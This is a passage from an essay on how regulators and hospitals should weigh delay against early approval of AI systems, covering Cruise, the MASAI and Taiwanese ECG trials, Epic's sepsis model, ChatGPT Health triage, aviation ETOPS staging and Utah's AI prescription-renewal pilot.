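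The case of Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gives some idea of how far a backlash can go. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended the company's permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented safety information, and General Motors gave up its robotaxi business in December 2024. Waymo kept operating and expanded. The accident helped end Cruise's business but did not stop the industry, although a crash that killed several children might have had a wider effect.

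Kalra acknowledged this risk. She told RAND that a major backlash could lead to more deaths than anything else, and that the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Christopher Morrison, an injury researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, made a similar point to Medical Xpress (2017), saying that statistics were not the only consideration and that people's tolerance for machine error would also matter. Neither disputed that waiting does harm.

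### Two trials that measured a benefit

The RAND figures are hypothetical, but for some medical systems we have randomised trials.

Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in Swedish breast screening. In the MASAI trial, software marked suspicious areas and gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual two readers.

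Finding more cancers does not help patients if the extra ones would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are not found at screening but are diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI support to 18% more. But the researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did.

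Screening with the software also found a larger share of the cancers, 80.5% compared with 73.8%, without raising more false alarms. According to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, it detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5.0 and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Nobody has shown that fewer women died as a result.

The final results appeared almost five years after the first women joined the trial. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier interim analysis of 80,033 women, which suggested that the software found at least as many cancers as two radiologists. A screening programme with plenty of radiologists still had little reason to hurry, because its patients already had two readers and the final results are compatible with anything from 62 fewer to 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. A programme that was postponing appointments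 for lack of radiologists had a much better reason to start early.

*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Taiwanese trial of software that uses an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a hospital patient's risk of dying. The trial covered 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the physician received the software's report and a warning if the risk was high. Within 90 days, 3.6% of these patients died, compared with 4.3% of the others. That is seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from fewer than one to about 13.

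Eric Topol, an American cardiologist, had just reviewed 88 randomised trials of medical AI and found none that made reducing deaths its main goal. The result is therefore important, but the effect seems too large for a warning message to achieve. Among high-risk patients, 0.2% died of heart disease with the alert and 2.4% without it, a reduction of more than 90%. The same physicians also treated both groups. If they gave flagged patients time that they would otherwise have spent on the rest, the trial would exaggerate the benefit.

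Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who did not take part, suggested in the American Heart Association's *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (2023) that the extra attention from clinicians might explain the result better than the predictions. The explanation makes no difference to a patient whose life the alert saves, but it matters to a hospital choosing what to buy, because a simpler warning might prompt the same attention and doctors may stop responding once the alerts become routine.

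Later trials have tested similar software for other purposes. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes one in emergency departments, where the software was used to recognise a type of heart attack that needs urgent treatment. The typical time to reopen the blocked artery fell from 96 to 82 minutes. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* tested software that looked for weak pumping of the heart in hospital patients, and deaths did not differ significantly (4.3% with it and 4.5% without). Neither trial repeats the 2024 one, so the evidence for that software's effect on deaths still comes from one study.

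### Two systems that people used before anyone outside had tested them

Epic, which supplies electronic records to many American hospitals, also offered them a model that warns of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals had it by the time Wong and colleagues published an independent test in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. Across 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct.

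Between a patient with sepsis and a patient without, the model gave the higher score to the one with sepsis 63% of the time. Epic had reported figures between 76% and 83%. The model caught 183 patients whom clinicians had not given antibiotics promptly, but it produced 38 alerts for every such patient it caught.

Epic revised its sepsis model in 2022, the medical news site STAT reported. The company advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it and adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. It also made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics, because a doctor who orders them often suspects an infection already, and a warning at that point comes too late to be useful. A hospital would still have to test the new version on its own records to find out whether the changes worked.

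The Epic model was probably closer to useless than deadly, since clinicians continued to look for sepsis themselves. A chatbot that advises people at home has no clinician to catch its mistakes. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises people on how urgently to see a doctor. Weeks later, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that ChatGPT Health had recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies.

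The researchers had written 60 case descriptions and presented each in 16 variants that differed in details such as the patient's race or a friend's reassuring remark. Three physicians had decided how urgent each case was. But only four descriptions were clear emergencies, covering two conditions: a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The 52% represents 33 undertriaged responses out of 64, and 28 of those 33 concerned asthma. The chatbot undertriaged ketoacidosis in 5 of 32 responses, or 16%. In a supplementary test of four textbook emergencies, including stroke, it undertriaged none.

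Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argued in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the figure depends on how the original researchers asked the question. The original prompt made the chatbot choose one of four letters without asking anything first. They gave the same four emergencies to six other models, which undertriaged 17% of the time with the original prompt. When they rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% if the models could answer freely and 21% if they were asked for a single letter.

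For the two emergencies described without test results, the advice in the free answers was mostly to be seen that day and, in the ketoacidosis case, to go to an emergency department if a blood test was abnormal. The scoring counted this as too slow. A doctor who reviewed a sample of answers also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to an emergency department.

This is a good reason not to quote 52% as the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses. It does not show that the product is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test the product itself. They also did not examine a finding that may be more serious. When a man wrote that he had thought about taking a lot of pills, ChatGPT Health showed a crisis helpline in all 16 variants without laboratory results and in none of the 16 that included normal results.

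Newer general-purpose models still make errors of this kind. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* found that ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged high-risk breathing problems in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8, and Grok 4.1 in 11. None of these studies measured how often people misjudge such problems without a chatbot, which we would also need to know to decide whether they are better off with one.

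### A rule for choosing between approval and more testing

A regulator can use a simple formula to compare the harm from delay with the harm from trusting too early. Let *b* be the number of lives a good system saves each year, *h* the number a bad one takes each year, and *p* the chance that the system is bad. Further testing would take *T* years. If the regulator approves a bad system now, discovering the problem and withdrawing the system would take *D* years.

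If the system is good, waiting costs *bT* lives. If it is bad, approving it now costs *hD*. Weighting each by its probability, the regulator should approve now if

(1 − *p*)*bT* > *phD*

Suppose a good system saves 100 lives a year, a bad one causes 300 deaths a year, the chance that the system is bad is 20%, and testing takes two years. Waiting then loses 0.8 × 100 × 2 = 160 lives on average. Approving now loses an average of 0.2 × 300 = 60 lives for each year before a bad system is withdrawn, which is 60 lives if withdrawal takes one year and 240 if it takes four. The regulator should approve in the first case and wait in the second. The expected losses are equal if withdrawal takes two years and eight months.

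Surveillance can therefore matter as much as the evidence gathered before approval. Approval is the better choice if the chance that the system is bad is below 40% when *D* is one year, or below about 14% when *D* is four years.

The formula assumes that the extra testing settles the matter, that everybody starts using the system at once, and that a bad approval does no damage beyond the deaths it causes directly. The table shows what happens when we relax these assumptions one at a time.

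| Case (invented figures) | Expected deaths from waiting | Expected deaths from approving now | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad system withdrawn after 1 year | 160 | 60 | Approve |
| Bad system withdrawn after 4 years | 160 | 240 | Wait |
| The same, but the test makes mistakes | 240 | 228 | Approve, narrowly |
| Withdrawn after 4 years, but use spreads gradually over 10 years | 160 | 48 | Approve |
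| Withdrawn after 1 year, but the scandal delays later systems and costs 600 lives | 160 | 180 | Wait |

In the third row, the test wrongly fails one in five good systems, keeping them off the market for another five years, and wrongly passes one in 20 bad systems. Waiting becomes less attractive because it no longer guarantees the right answer. A regulator who says more evidence is always better should be able to say how often the proposed test would reject a system that works.

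Testing can also fail to settle the matter because the software changes. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that version 2.1 gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. The newer version looks better, but a programme that waited for the trial and then bought version 2.1 would be using software the trial did not test.

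The fourth row is a simple version of RAND's argument. A bad system does little harm if few people use it before it is withdrawn, while delaying a good one postpones all its later benefits. But slow uptake can also make *D* longer, because harm is harder to detect when there are few users. The argument does not apply to an update that reaches every hospital on the same day.

The last row adds the loss of public trust. Nobody can measure this loss reliably, and anyone who wants to block a system can always imagine a large one. The formula at least shows how large it would have to be to justify waiting. In the case with one year to withdrawal, the loss of trust from a scandal would have to cause more than 500 deaths.

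The rule favours adopting the Taiwanese alerts in hospitals like those in the trial. A hospital with 10,000 similar patients a year could expect to prevent about 70 deaths. Suppose its committee gives the system only an even chance of working, and a second trial would take three years. Waiting would be justified only if a bad system would cause more than 210 deaths before the hospital withdrew it. A warning that leaves ordinary care in place seems unlikely to do that. To justify waiting, the committee would need a specific reason to expect harm, even if a working system prevented only about four deaths a year, the bottom of the plausible range.

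Such a calculation is only as reliable as its inputs, and *p* is usually a guess. The Epic case suggests that a committee should assume a higher *p* when all the evidence comes from the developer. The calculation can't be done for ChatGPT Health because nobody has measured *b*.

Some objections cannot be expressed as a number of lives. Under the formula, a regulator would approve a system that saved many urban patients even if it harmed a smaller number of rural ones. The formula also leaves out a defendant's right to challenge a score used to keep him in jail. A regulator should first rule out options that shift serious risks onto people who do not benefit or that deny the right to a reasoned decision, then use the formula to choose among the rest.

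### Why regulators may refuse too often

When a regulator delays a good system, nobody can identify the people who would have lived, while the victims of a dangerous system it approved are known and their families can sue. In the Taiwanese trial, about 43 of every 1,000 patients without the alert died. If the alert would have saved seven of them, no doctor or relative could say which seven, and their death certificates would list only the illness.

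Politicians react to the deaths they can see. Alexander Schmidt, then head of the US Food and Drug Administration, complained in 1974 that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise the agency for approving drugs, but he could find none about its failure to approve one. An official who learns from this will ask for another study whenever in doubt.

Suppose a regulator counts each death from a bad approval as heavily as three deaths from delay. In the case with one year to withdrawal, the 60 expected deaths from approval then count as 180. That exceeds the 160 expected from waiting, so the regulator refuses, and on average 100 more people die than if it had approved.

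The extra weight may be justified. Many people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to prevent one, and engineers already count safety more heavily than cost when they apply ALARP. But a regulator who uses such a weight should publish it, so that others can argue about whether three is right. If the weight only reflects the regulator's fear of a hearing, it doesn't justify making patients wait.

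People harmed by delay can sometimes draw attention to the harm. AIDS activists demonstrated outside the Food and Drug Administration in 1988, and the agency sped up access to new drugs in the following years. The activists knew they were ill and which drugs they were waiting for, but someone whose cancer a radiologist will miss next year does not know to protest.

Regulators do not always give in to this pressure either. Mark Rosekind, who headed the American road safety agency, said in 2016 that "we can't stand idly by while we wait for the perfect", according to RAND. His agency had a yearly count of road deaths, which made the harm from the existing system unusually easy to see, whereas few hospitals have a similar count of missed diagnoses.

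### The pressure to sell early

A company has the opposite incentive. It earns nothing from a system until customers use it, and it may never pay for harm that nobody traces to its product. It also produces much of the evidence that others use to estimate *b* and *p*.

This affects how companies present even good results. Femtech Insider reported that ScreenPoint Medical, which makes the software in the MASAI trial, highlighted a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial did measure that difference, but chance could explain it. The defensible claim is that the software was not much worse than a second radiologist on this measure and saved a lot of work. That is less exciting, but it is enough to justify buying the software in many places.

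Researchers can have a stake too. Lin and colleagues disclosed that several of them might profit from use of the electrocardiogram software outside Taiwan's military hospitals. Kalra's husband was president of a robotics company and had worked on Google's driverless cars, though RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the report. These interests don't make the findings false, but they are a reason to want a second trial by people with nothing to gain, and to check a model's assumptions, as anyone can do with RAND's.

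Companies sometimes want high standards. A firm that has already paid for a large trial may ask regulators to require one from everybody, because this keeps cheaper competitors out. A hospital committee should be as suspicious of a vendor who calls a rival's product untested as of one who says patients are dying for lack of its own.

Cautious regulators and impatient companies often deal with different products, so they don't reliably balance each other. A company usually has to satisfy a regulator before it can sell diagnostic software as a medical device, but ChatGPT Health reached millions of people within weeks. Medical Economics described the triage study, published after the launch, as the first independent verdict on it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that such tools may need safety evaluation before launch, as medical devices do. If regulators tighten the rules for devices while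 consumer chatbots remain outside them, patients may wait longer for systems that doctors supervise and meanwhile use chatbots that nobody supervises.

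## Options between approval and refusal

A regulator who has doubts about a system can approve part of what its developer wants. Under staged approval, the regulator permits narrow use first, widens the permission as evidence accumulates, and can withdraw it. A hospital can introduce a system in the same way, even if the regulator has already allowed wider use.

### Four stages for one system

Suppose a hospital wants software that examines chest X-rays and clears healthy patients without a radiologist. It could get there in four stages.

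| Stage (invented figures) | What the software does | Evidence needed to move up | Event that moves it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running | Reads 10,000 X-rays, but nobody treating the patients sees the results | It misses no more serious disease than the radiologists did, judging by later diagnoses | The hospital ends the trial if the software misses far more than its developer claimed |
| Advice only | Shows its reading after the radiologist has recorded hers | Radiologists find more disease with it, and reject most wrong readings planted in practice cases | Radiologists start to accept the planted errors |
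| Narrow action | Clears the fifth of adult X-rays that it rates most clearly normal | Radiologists re-read a random sample for a year and find serious disease in fewer than 1 in 1,000 | More misses than chance can explain, or a new type of scanner |
| Wider use | Clears half of all adult X-rays | Re-reading continues | The same events, or too few radiologists to do the re-reading |

Silent running shows whether the developer's accuracy figures hold for this hospital's patients and scanners, without exposing anyone to the software's mistakes. A few months of silent running might have warned hospitals about Epic's sepsis model. But it can't show how staff would respond to the software, because they never see the output. Silent running also raises an ethical problem if the software marks a tumour that the radiologist missed. The hospital should decide beforehand who will look at such cases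 and how soon.

Good results at the advice stage do not show that the software can work alone, since the radiologists may have caught its worst mistakes. The hospital therefore has to keep a record of the software's original reading of each X-ray. But if radiologists rarely question the software, letting it clear only the easiest X-rays on its own and re-reading a sample of them may protect patients better than letting it advise on all X-rays.

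### How twin-engine airliners came to cross oceans

Aviation regulators settled a dispute about twin-engine aircraft in stages. If one engine fails over the ocean, the aircraft has to reach an airport on the other. American rules therefore kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of an adequate airport, flying on one engine. Airlines wanted to fly them further because they burn less fuel than aircraft with three or four engines. McDonnell Douglas, which had no long-range twin to sell, objected in 1984 that no economic gain could balance the possible harm of relaxing the limit too early.

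The Federal Aviation Administration's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) describes how the agency gradually relaxed its limit on how far flights could be from an airport. In 1977 it allowed flights in the Caribbean to be up to 75 minutes from an airport. For longer distances, it set a maximum rate at which the airplane's type of engine could shut down in flight. CustomsMobile reproduces the current regulation, which includes the maximum rates for the longest flights.

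| Year | Minutes from an airport | Engine shutdowns allowed per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated chance of losing both engines, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 120 | 0.05 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1988 | 180 | 0.02 | 1 in 420 million |
| 2000 | 207, in the North Pacific only | 0.02 | 1 in 360 million |
| 2007 | More than 180, in certain regions | 0.01 | 1 in 1.25 billion, at 240 minutes |

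The last column comes from a simple calculation. If each engine fails at a rate of *r* per hour, the chance that one of the two fails in an hour is 2*r*. The chance that the other then fails during the *D* hours it takes to reach an airport is *rD*, so the chance of losing both is 2*r*²*D*. Doubling *D* doubles this risk, but halving the failure rate cuts it to a quarter. As engines became more reliable, aircraft could therefore fly further from an airport while the risk fell.

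Making the same mistake on both engines raises the risk, so the FAA also restricts maintenance on both at once. Other requirements cover dangers unrelated to engines. For example, fire suppression systems in the cargo hold must last for the longest permitted diversion plus 15 minutes.

The FAA required experience from both the aircraft and the airline at each step. A combination of aircraft and engine normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service before the FAA would assess it. An airline needed 12 months' experience with that combination before it could fly 120 minutes from an airport, and another 12 months at that distance before it could fly 180. The FAA occasionally allowed smaller extensions of 15%, which raised 120 minutes to 138 and later 180 to 207.

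The FAA can also shorten the permitted distance or revoke an airline's approval, but not just because the shutdown rate exceeds the limit. In the FAA's example, an airline with 100 twin-engine aircraft that each fly ten hours a day accumulates 730,000 engine-hours a year, and could have seven shutdowns in that time without exceeding a rate of 0.01 per 1,000 hours. An airline with ten such aircraft would exceed that rate after one shutdown. Airlines therefore have to investigate every shutdown, and the FAA intervenes if repeated shutdowns have a common cause that the airline has not fixed.

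Twin-engine airliners made fewer than 1,000 of these extended flights a month in 1985 and more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Shutdown rates fell to 0.01 or lower, at most half the lowest rate the Federal Aviation Administration had once thought the industry could achieve. Engines might have improved anyway, because shutdowns are expensive for airlines, but the stages added an incentive by allowing shorter routes as reliability improved.

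These requirements also delayed good aircraft. An airline that bought a new type of twin would have had to wait two years to use its full range. For the Boeing 777, the FAA accepted tests in place of those two years in service, including 3,000 simulated flight cycles on an engine and eight three-hour diversions on one engine. In 1995 it approved the 777 for 180 minutes from its first day in service, while European regulators wanted to start with 120.

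AI developers may ask for a similar shortcut, but they have a weaker case. Boeing could study what had shut down earlier engines and test whether the new ones had the same faults, but nobody has a comparable list of the ways a new AI model can fail.

For an AI system, the closest equivalent to the distance from an airport is the time before someone can correct a mistake. A regulator can allow a longer time as the system proves more reliable.

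### Six conditions in place of an explanation

The FAA judged engines by their record and by the arrangements around them. Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026), in *The Open-Box Fallacy*, want regulators to judge AI in a similar way. They object to making knowledge of a model's internal workings the decisive test. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's thinking before letting her operate, they argue, because examinations, supervision, liability and the power to withdraw her licence do the work instead. They propose six conditions:

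- **Scope:** the permission covers a specific use, since a model that does one task well may fail at a similar one.
- **Checking:** someone independent can check the outputs, for example by mathematical proof or a clinical trial.
- **Monitoring:** someone looks for failures and declining performance after release.
- **Accountability:** a named person or organisation is responsible.
- **Contestability:** people affected by a decision can obtain reasons and appeal.
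- **Revocation:** the thresholds for withdrawing the system, and the person who decides, are fixed in advance.

Each condition scores 1 if the developer and user have met and documented it, and 0 if they have not. The overall result is the lowest of the six scores:

result = min(*v*₁, *v*₂, …, *v*₆)

A high accuracy score therefore cannot make up for having no way to withdraw the system.

Only one of the six conditions in this scheme requires explanation, and it is limited to giving reasons to people who appeal. The other five do not require anyone to understand the model's internals. The developer of a large neural network would find all six easier to meet than a demand to explain the network, because it can write a withdrawal plan in a few weeks but may never be able to explain the network. A developer whose model is a score sheet that a nurse can total by hand can already explain it, so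 the scheme adds five demands.

Konrad and colleagues argue that understanding a model is not enough. They cite a clinical study in which a model's internal representations revealed hazards more reliably than its answers did, by 53 percentage points. Engineers could see that the information was in the model but could not get the model to use it. This is a good reason not to treat inspection as sufficient, but inspection can still be necessary when reading the model is the safest way to find a dangerous rule, as it was with the pneumonia patients who had asthma.

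The scheme is also very strict. Konrad and colleagues report a 2024 review of 692 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which only 62 devices (9.0%) had documents that included a prospective study to monitor them after they went on sale. They write that their rule would block approval of a device with this gap, which would mean refusing up to 630 devices. Devices without such a study still get some monitoring, because manufacturers must report serious injuries they learn about. But these reports miss harm that nobody connects with the device, such as a tumour it overlooked.

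Konrad and colleagues also rate the existing rules in medicine, credit, employment, autonomous systems and criminal justice as high, medium or low on each condition. Every field has at least one low rating. If a low rating counts as a failure, nobody could approve an AI system in any of these fields today. Many of the human services AI would replace would also fail, since few hospitals count missed diagnoses.

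A regulator could avoid most of these refusals by requiring different conditions at each stage. Silent running needs a defined scope and a way to check the outputs, but not an appeal procedure, because the outputs affect nobody. Software that clears patients by itself should meet all six conditions. A system that didn't meet a condition for the next stage would stay at its current stage until it did.

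None of the six conditions requires the system to do better than what it replaces. A hospital could document that its software meets all six even if the software misses more cancers than the hospital's radiologists do. Konrad and colleagues accept that meeting the conditions only allows a regulator to consider a system, so the regulator still has to compare it with what it would replace.

### The FDA's plans for changes

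Staging is harder when the software keeps changing, because the permission given to an old version may not be justified for a new one. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA approve a device together with changes its maker plans to make later. Under the agency's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the maker should describe the changes, explain how it will test them and assess their risks. The maker of X-ray software might propose to retrain it every year and release the new version only if it misses no more disease than the old one, overall and in children. If the FDA agrees, the maker can release each version that passes to hospitals without a new application.

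This is a sensible compromise between ignoring updates and starting the review again after each one. The changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a maker could not use such a plan to turn an advisory tool into one that clears patients on its own. But the maker usually runs the tests and might read the results too generously, so the FDA needs access to them.

Some software never goes through this process. Under American law, software that supports clinical decisions does not count as a medical device if it meets certain conditions. One condition, as Konrad and colleagues describe the FDA's 2026 guidance, is that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software. An explanation can therefore help a product that meets the several other conditions avoid review. But an explanation is a weak basis for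 an exemption unless the developer has shown that it helps clinicians reject bad advice, which explanations often fail to do.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by Doctronic renews prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the state waived the laws that reserve this task for licensed professionals, and the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. Fortune (2026) reported that officials hope to cut costs, prevent gaps in treatment and relieve doctors in rural areas.

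The patient confirms her identity and answers questions about her health and any side effects. The system checks the original prescription and can renew it for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it cannot start a treatment or change a dose. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes a list of about 190 common drugs that excludes controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory tests.

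In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, doctors must review the first 250 decisions in each drug class before the system can handle that class alone, Medical Economics reported. The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* adds that they review the next 1,000 retrospectively. HLTH (2026) describes the later checks as a 10% sample, followed by random audits.

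If doctors review 250 decisions and find no dangerous mistakes, they can conclude only, by the rule of three, that such mistakes occur in fewer than about 1 in 80 cases. That may be enough for a skin cream, but not for a drug that can cause internal bleeding. To show a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the riskier drugs, doctors would have to review about 3,000 decisions without finding a dangerous mistake.

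In October 2026, doctors were still approving every renewal. According to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the doctors agreed with 91% of these recommendations. In the remaining cases it asked for more information or a further check, and the doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of them. By the doctors' judgement, the system would have wrongly renewed about 65 prescriptions and needlessly delayed about 87 for every 1,000 requests.

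Those 65 are not necessarily mistakes, because doctors also disagree with each other. Utah could measure how often they do by having two doctors independently review the same requests. It would also need to know how serious the disagreements were. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* includes a status report from about three months into the pilot. According to that report, the reported cases carried at most a "minor-to-moderate" risk, and nobody had reported a serious incident. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

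Critics wanted the system to have each patient's full medical record. In its May memorandum, the office replied that pharmacists, telehealth companies and busy clinics often renew prescriptions without one. It estimated that 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them might lose access under such a rule. But it admitted that the comparison was imperfect, because a pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face and a full record matters most for long-term illness. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or see a doctor by video, without requiring either.

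That comparison is reasonable, especially since the office proposed tighter limits on the riskier drugs. It wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. It also proposed that patients on certain blood thinners answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, receive only 30 days' supply at first and see a doctor after about 90 days. Like a shorter flying time to an airport, these rules limit how long a mistake can go uncorrected. The state has since removed several drugs, including one for irregular heartbeat, according to The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*.

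The pilot was weaker on accountability. Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the limit for renewals in the pilot. Under Konrad and colleagues' rule, these terms alone could have blocked the system, even though a doctor was approving every prescription. That seems too strict while doctors remain responsible, but the state should settle the question of liability before the system acts alone.

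The people who supervise the pilot may also lack the knowledge to judge when it is ready. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that the five-member board supervising the pilot is made up of AI specialists and has no doctors. In March, 11 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to halt the programme.

### How California withdrew Cruise's permits

California has long issued permits for self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. The Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry paying passengers.

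In August 2023, the California Public Utilities Commission let Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet, to at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. Cruise agreed. The department could therefore restrict Cruise's driverless cars without banning them.

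A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian on 2 October 2023. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial use, but let it continue testing with safety drivers. The department said that the cars were not safe for the public and that the first video Cruise had shown it ended before the dragging. Cruise denied withholding the footage. A law firm that Cruise hired found that employees had tried to play the full video, though a poor internet connection probably interfered, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

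The FAA would not revoke an airline's approval because of a single engine shutdown, but this accident revealed a specific fault. The car failed to recognise that a person was underneath it and tried to pull over, and every other car with the same software might have done the same. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct the software. A standard should therefore include triggers for particular events as well as for high failure rates. Misleading the regulator should be one of those events, because it casts doubt on all the company's other evidence.

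The department took 22 days to suspend Cruise, partly because it depended on the company to show it what had happened. Regulators could shorten such delays by requiring companies to automatically hand over complete recordings of every serious accident. They also need to hear about lesser problems. Since July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic law.

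### How staging goes wrong

Withdrawal works only if someone notices the problem. Suppose the hospital with the X-ray software re-reads 2,000 cleared X-rays a month. At the permitted rate of 1 in 1,000, it should find about two with serious disease. If it sounds an alarm at six or more, it will have a false alarm in fewer than 2% of months. If the software deteriorates and misses three times as many, the hospital has a 55% chance of noticing in the first month and an 80% chance of noticing within two.

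A small hospital that re-reads 200 cases a month has the same problem as an airline with ten aircraft. If it reacts to a single miss, it has a 91% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, but waiting for six misses in a month may mean it never notices a deterioration. Ten such hospitals could solve this by combining their results.

Cost is another reason to share the work. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, told the Harvard Gazette that people in large hospital systems say properly vetting a complex new algorithm can cost $300,000 to $500,000 (*AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*). At $400,000, a hospital system that uses the algorithm on 200,000 patients pays $2 per patient, while a hospital with 8,000 patients pays $50. Small hospitals may then have to do without the tool, though their patients might benefit most because these hospitals have fewer specialists.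 Cohen objects to repeating the same evaluation in many places without sharing the results. A central body could run the tests that are the same everywhere, and each hospital would then test the algorithm with its own patients, equipment and staff.

Permission can also widen without good evidence. A fixed number of reviews can become a formality. In July 2026, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, although Utah had said in the spring that most measures of benefit would come in later phases. Utah had not allowed the move by October. A second company, Nolla Health, had by then started a pilot that lets its AI write first prescriptions for acne. Origo reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild or moderate acne and certain drugs applied to the skin, and that doctors check the prescriptions at first, so the possible harm is small. But evidence that an AI can treat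 acne would not justify letting it prescribe heart drugs. To prevent permission from widening without evidence, a regulator can let each permission expire on a fixed date unless the company shows that it has met the conditions for extending it.

After a few years, a hospital may find it hard to manage without the tool. Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025 that after four Polish centres introduced AI, the share of colonoscopies performed without it in which doctors found precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the decline. If doctors lose skill, withdrawing a faulty tool could leave patients worse off than before it arrived, so a hospital may keep using it. Having radiologists read some X-rays without the software every week would help preserve their skill and reveal the software's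 errors.

A staged rollout also exposes the first users to the most uncertainty. Utah's office cited the value of its pilot's data as one reason to accept the remaining risk, but those data mostly benefit future patients. Asking people to take part is easier to defend if they can expect to do at least as well as they would without the system, know that they are dealing with an AI and can claim compensation if it harms them. People without a doctor may gain the most, but they are also the least free to refuse. If the system does not clear a renewal, Doctronic can refer the patient to a free video appointment with a doctor. Utah could require it to offer the same appointment to anyone who does not want an AI to decide.
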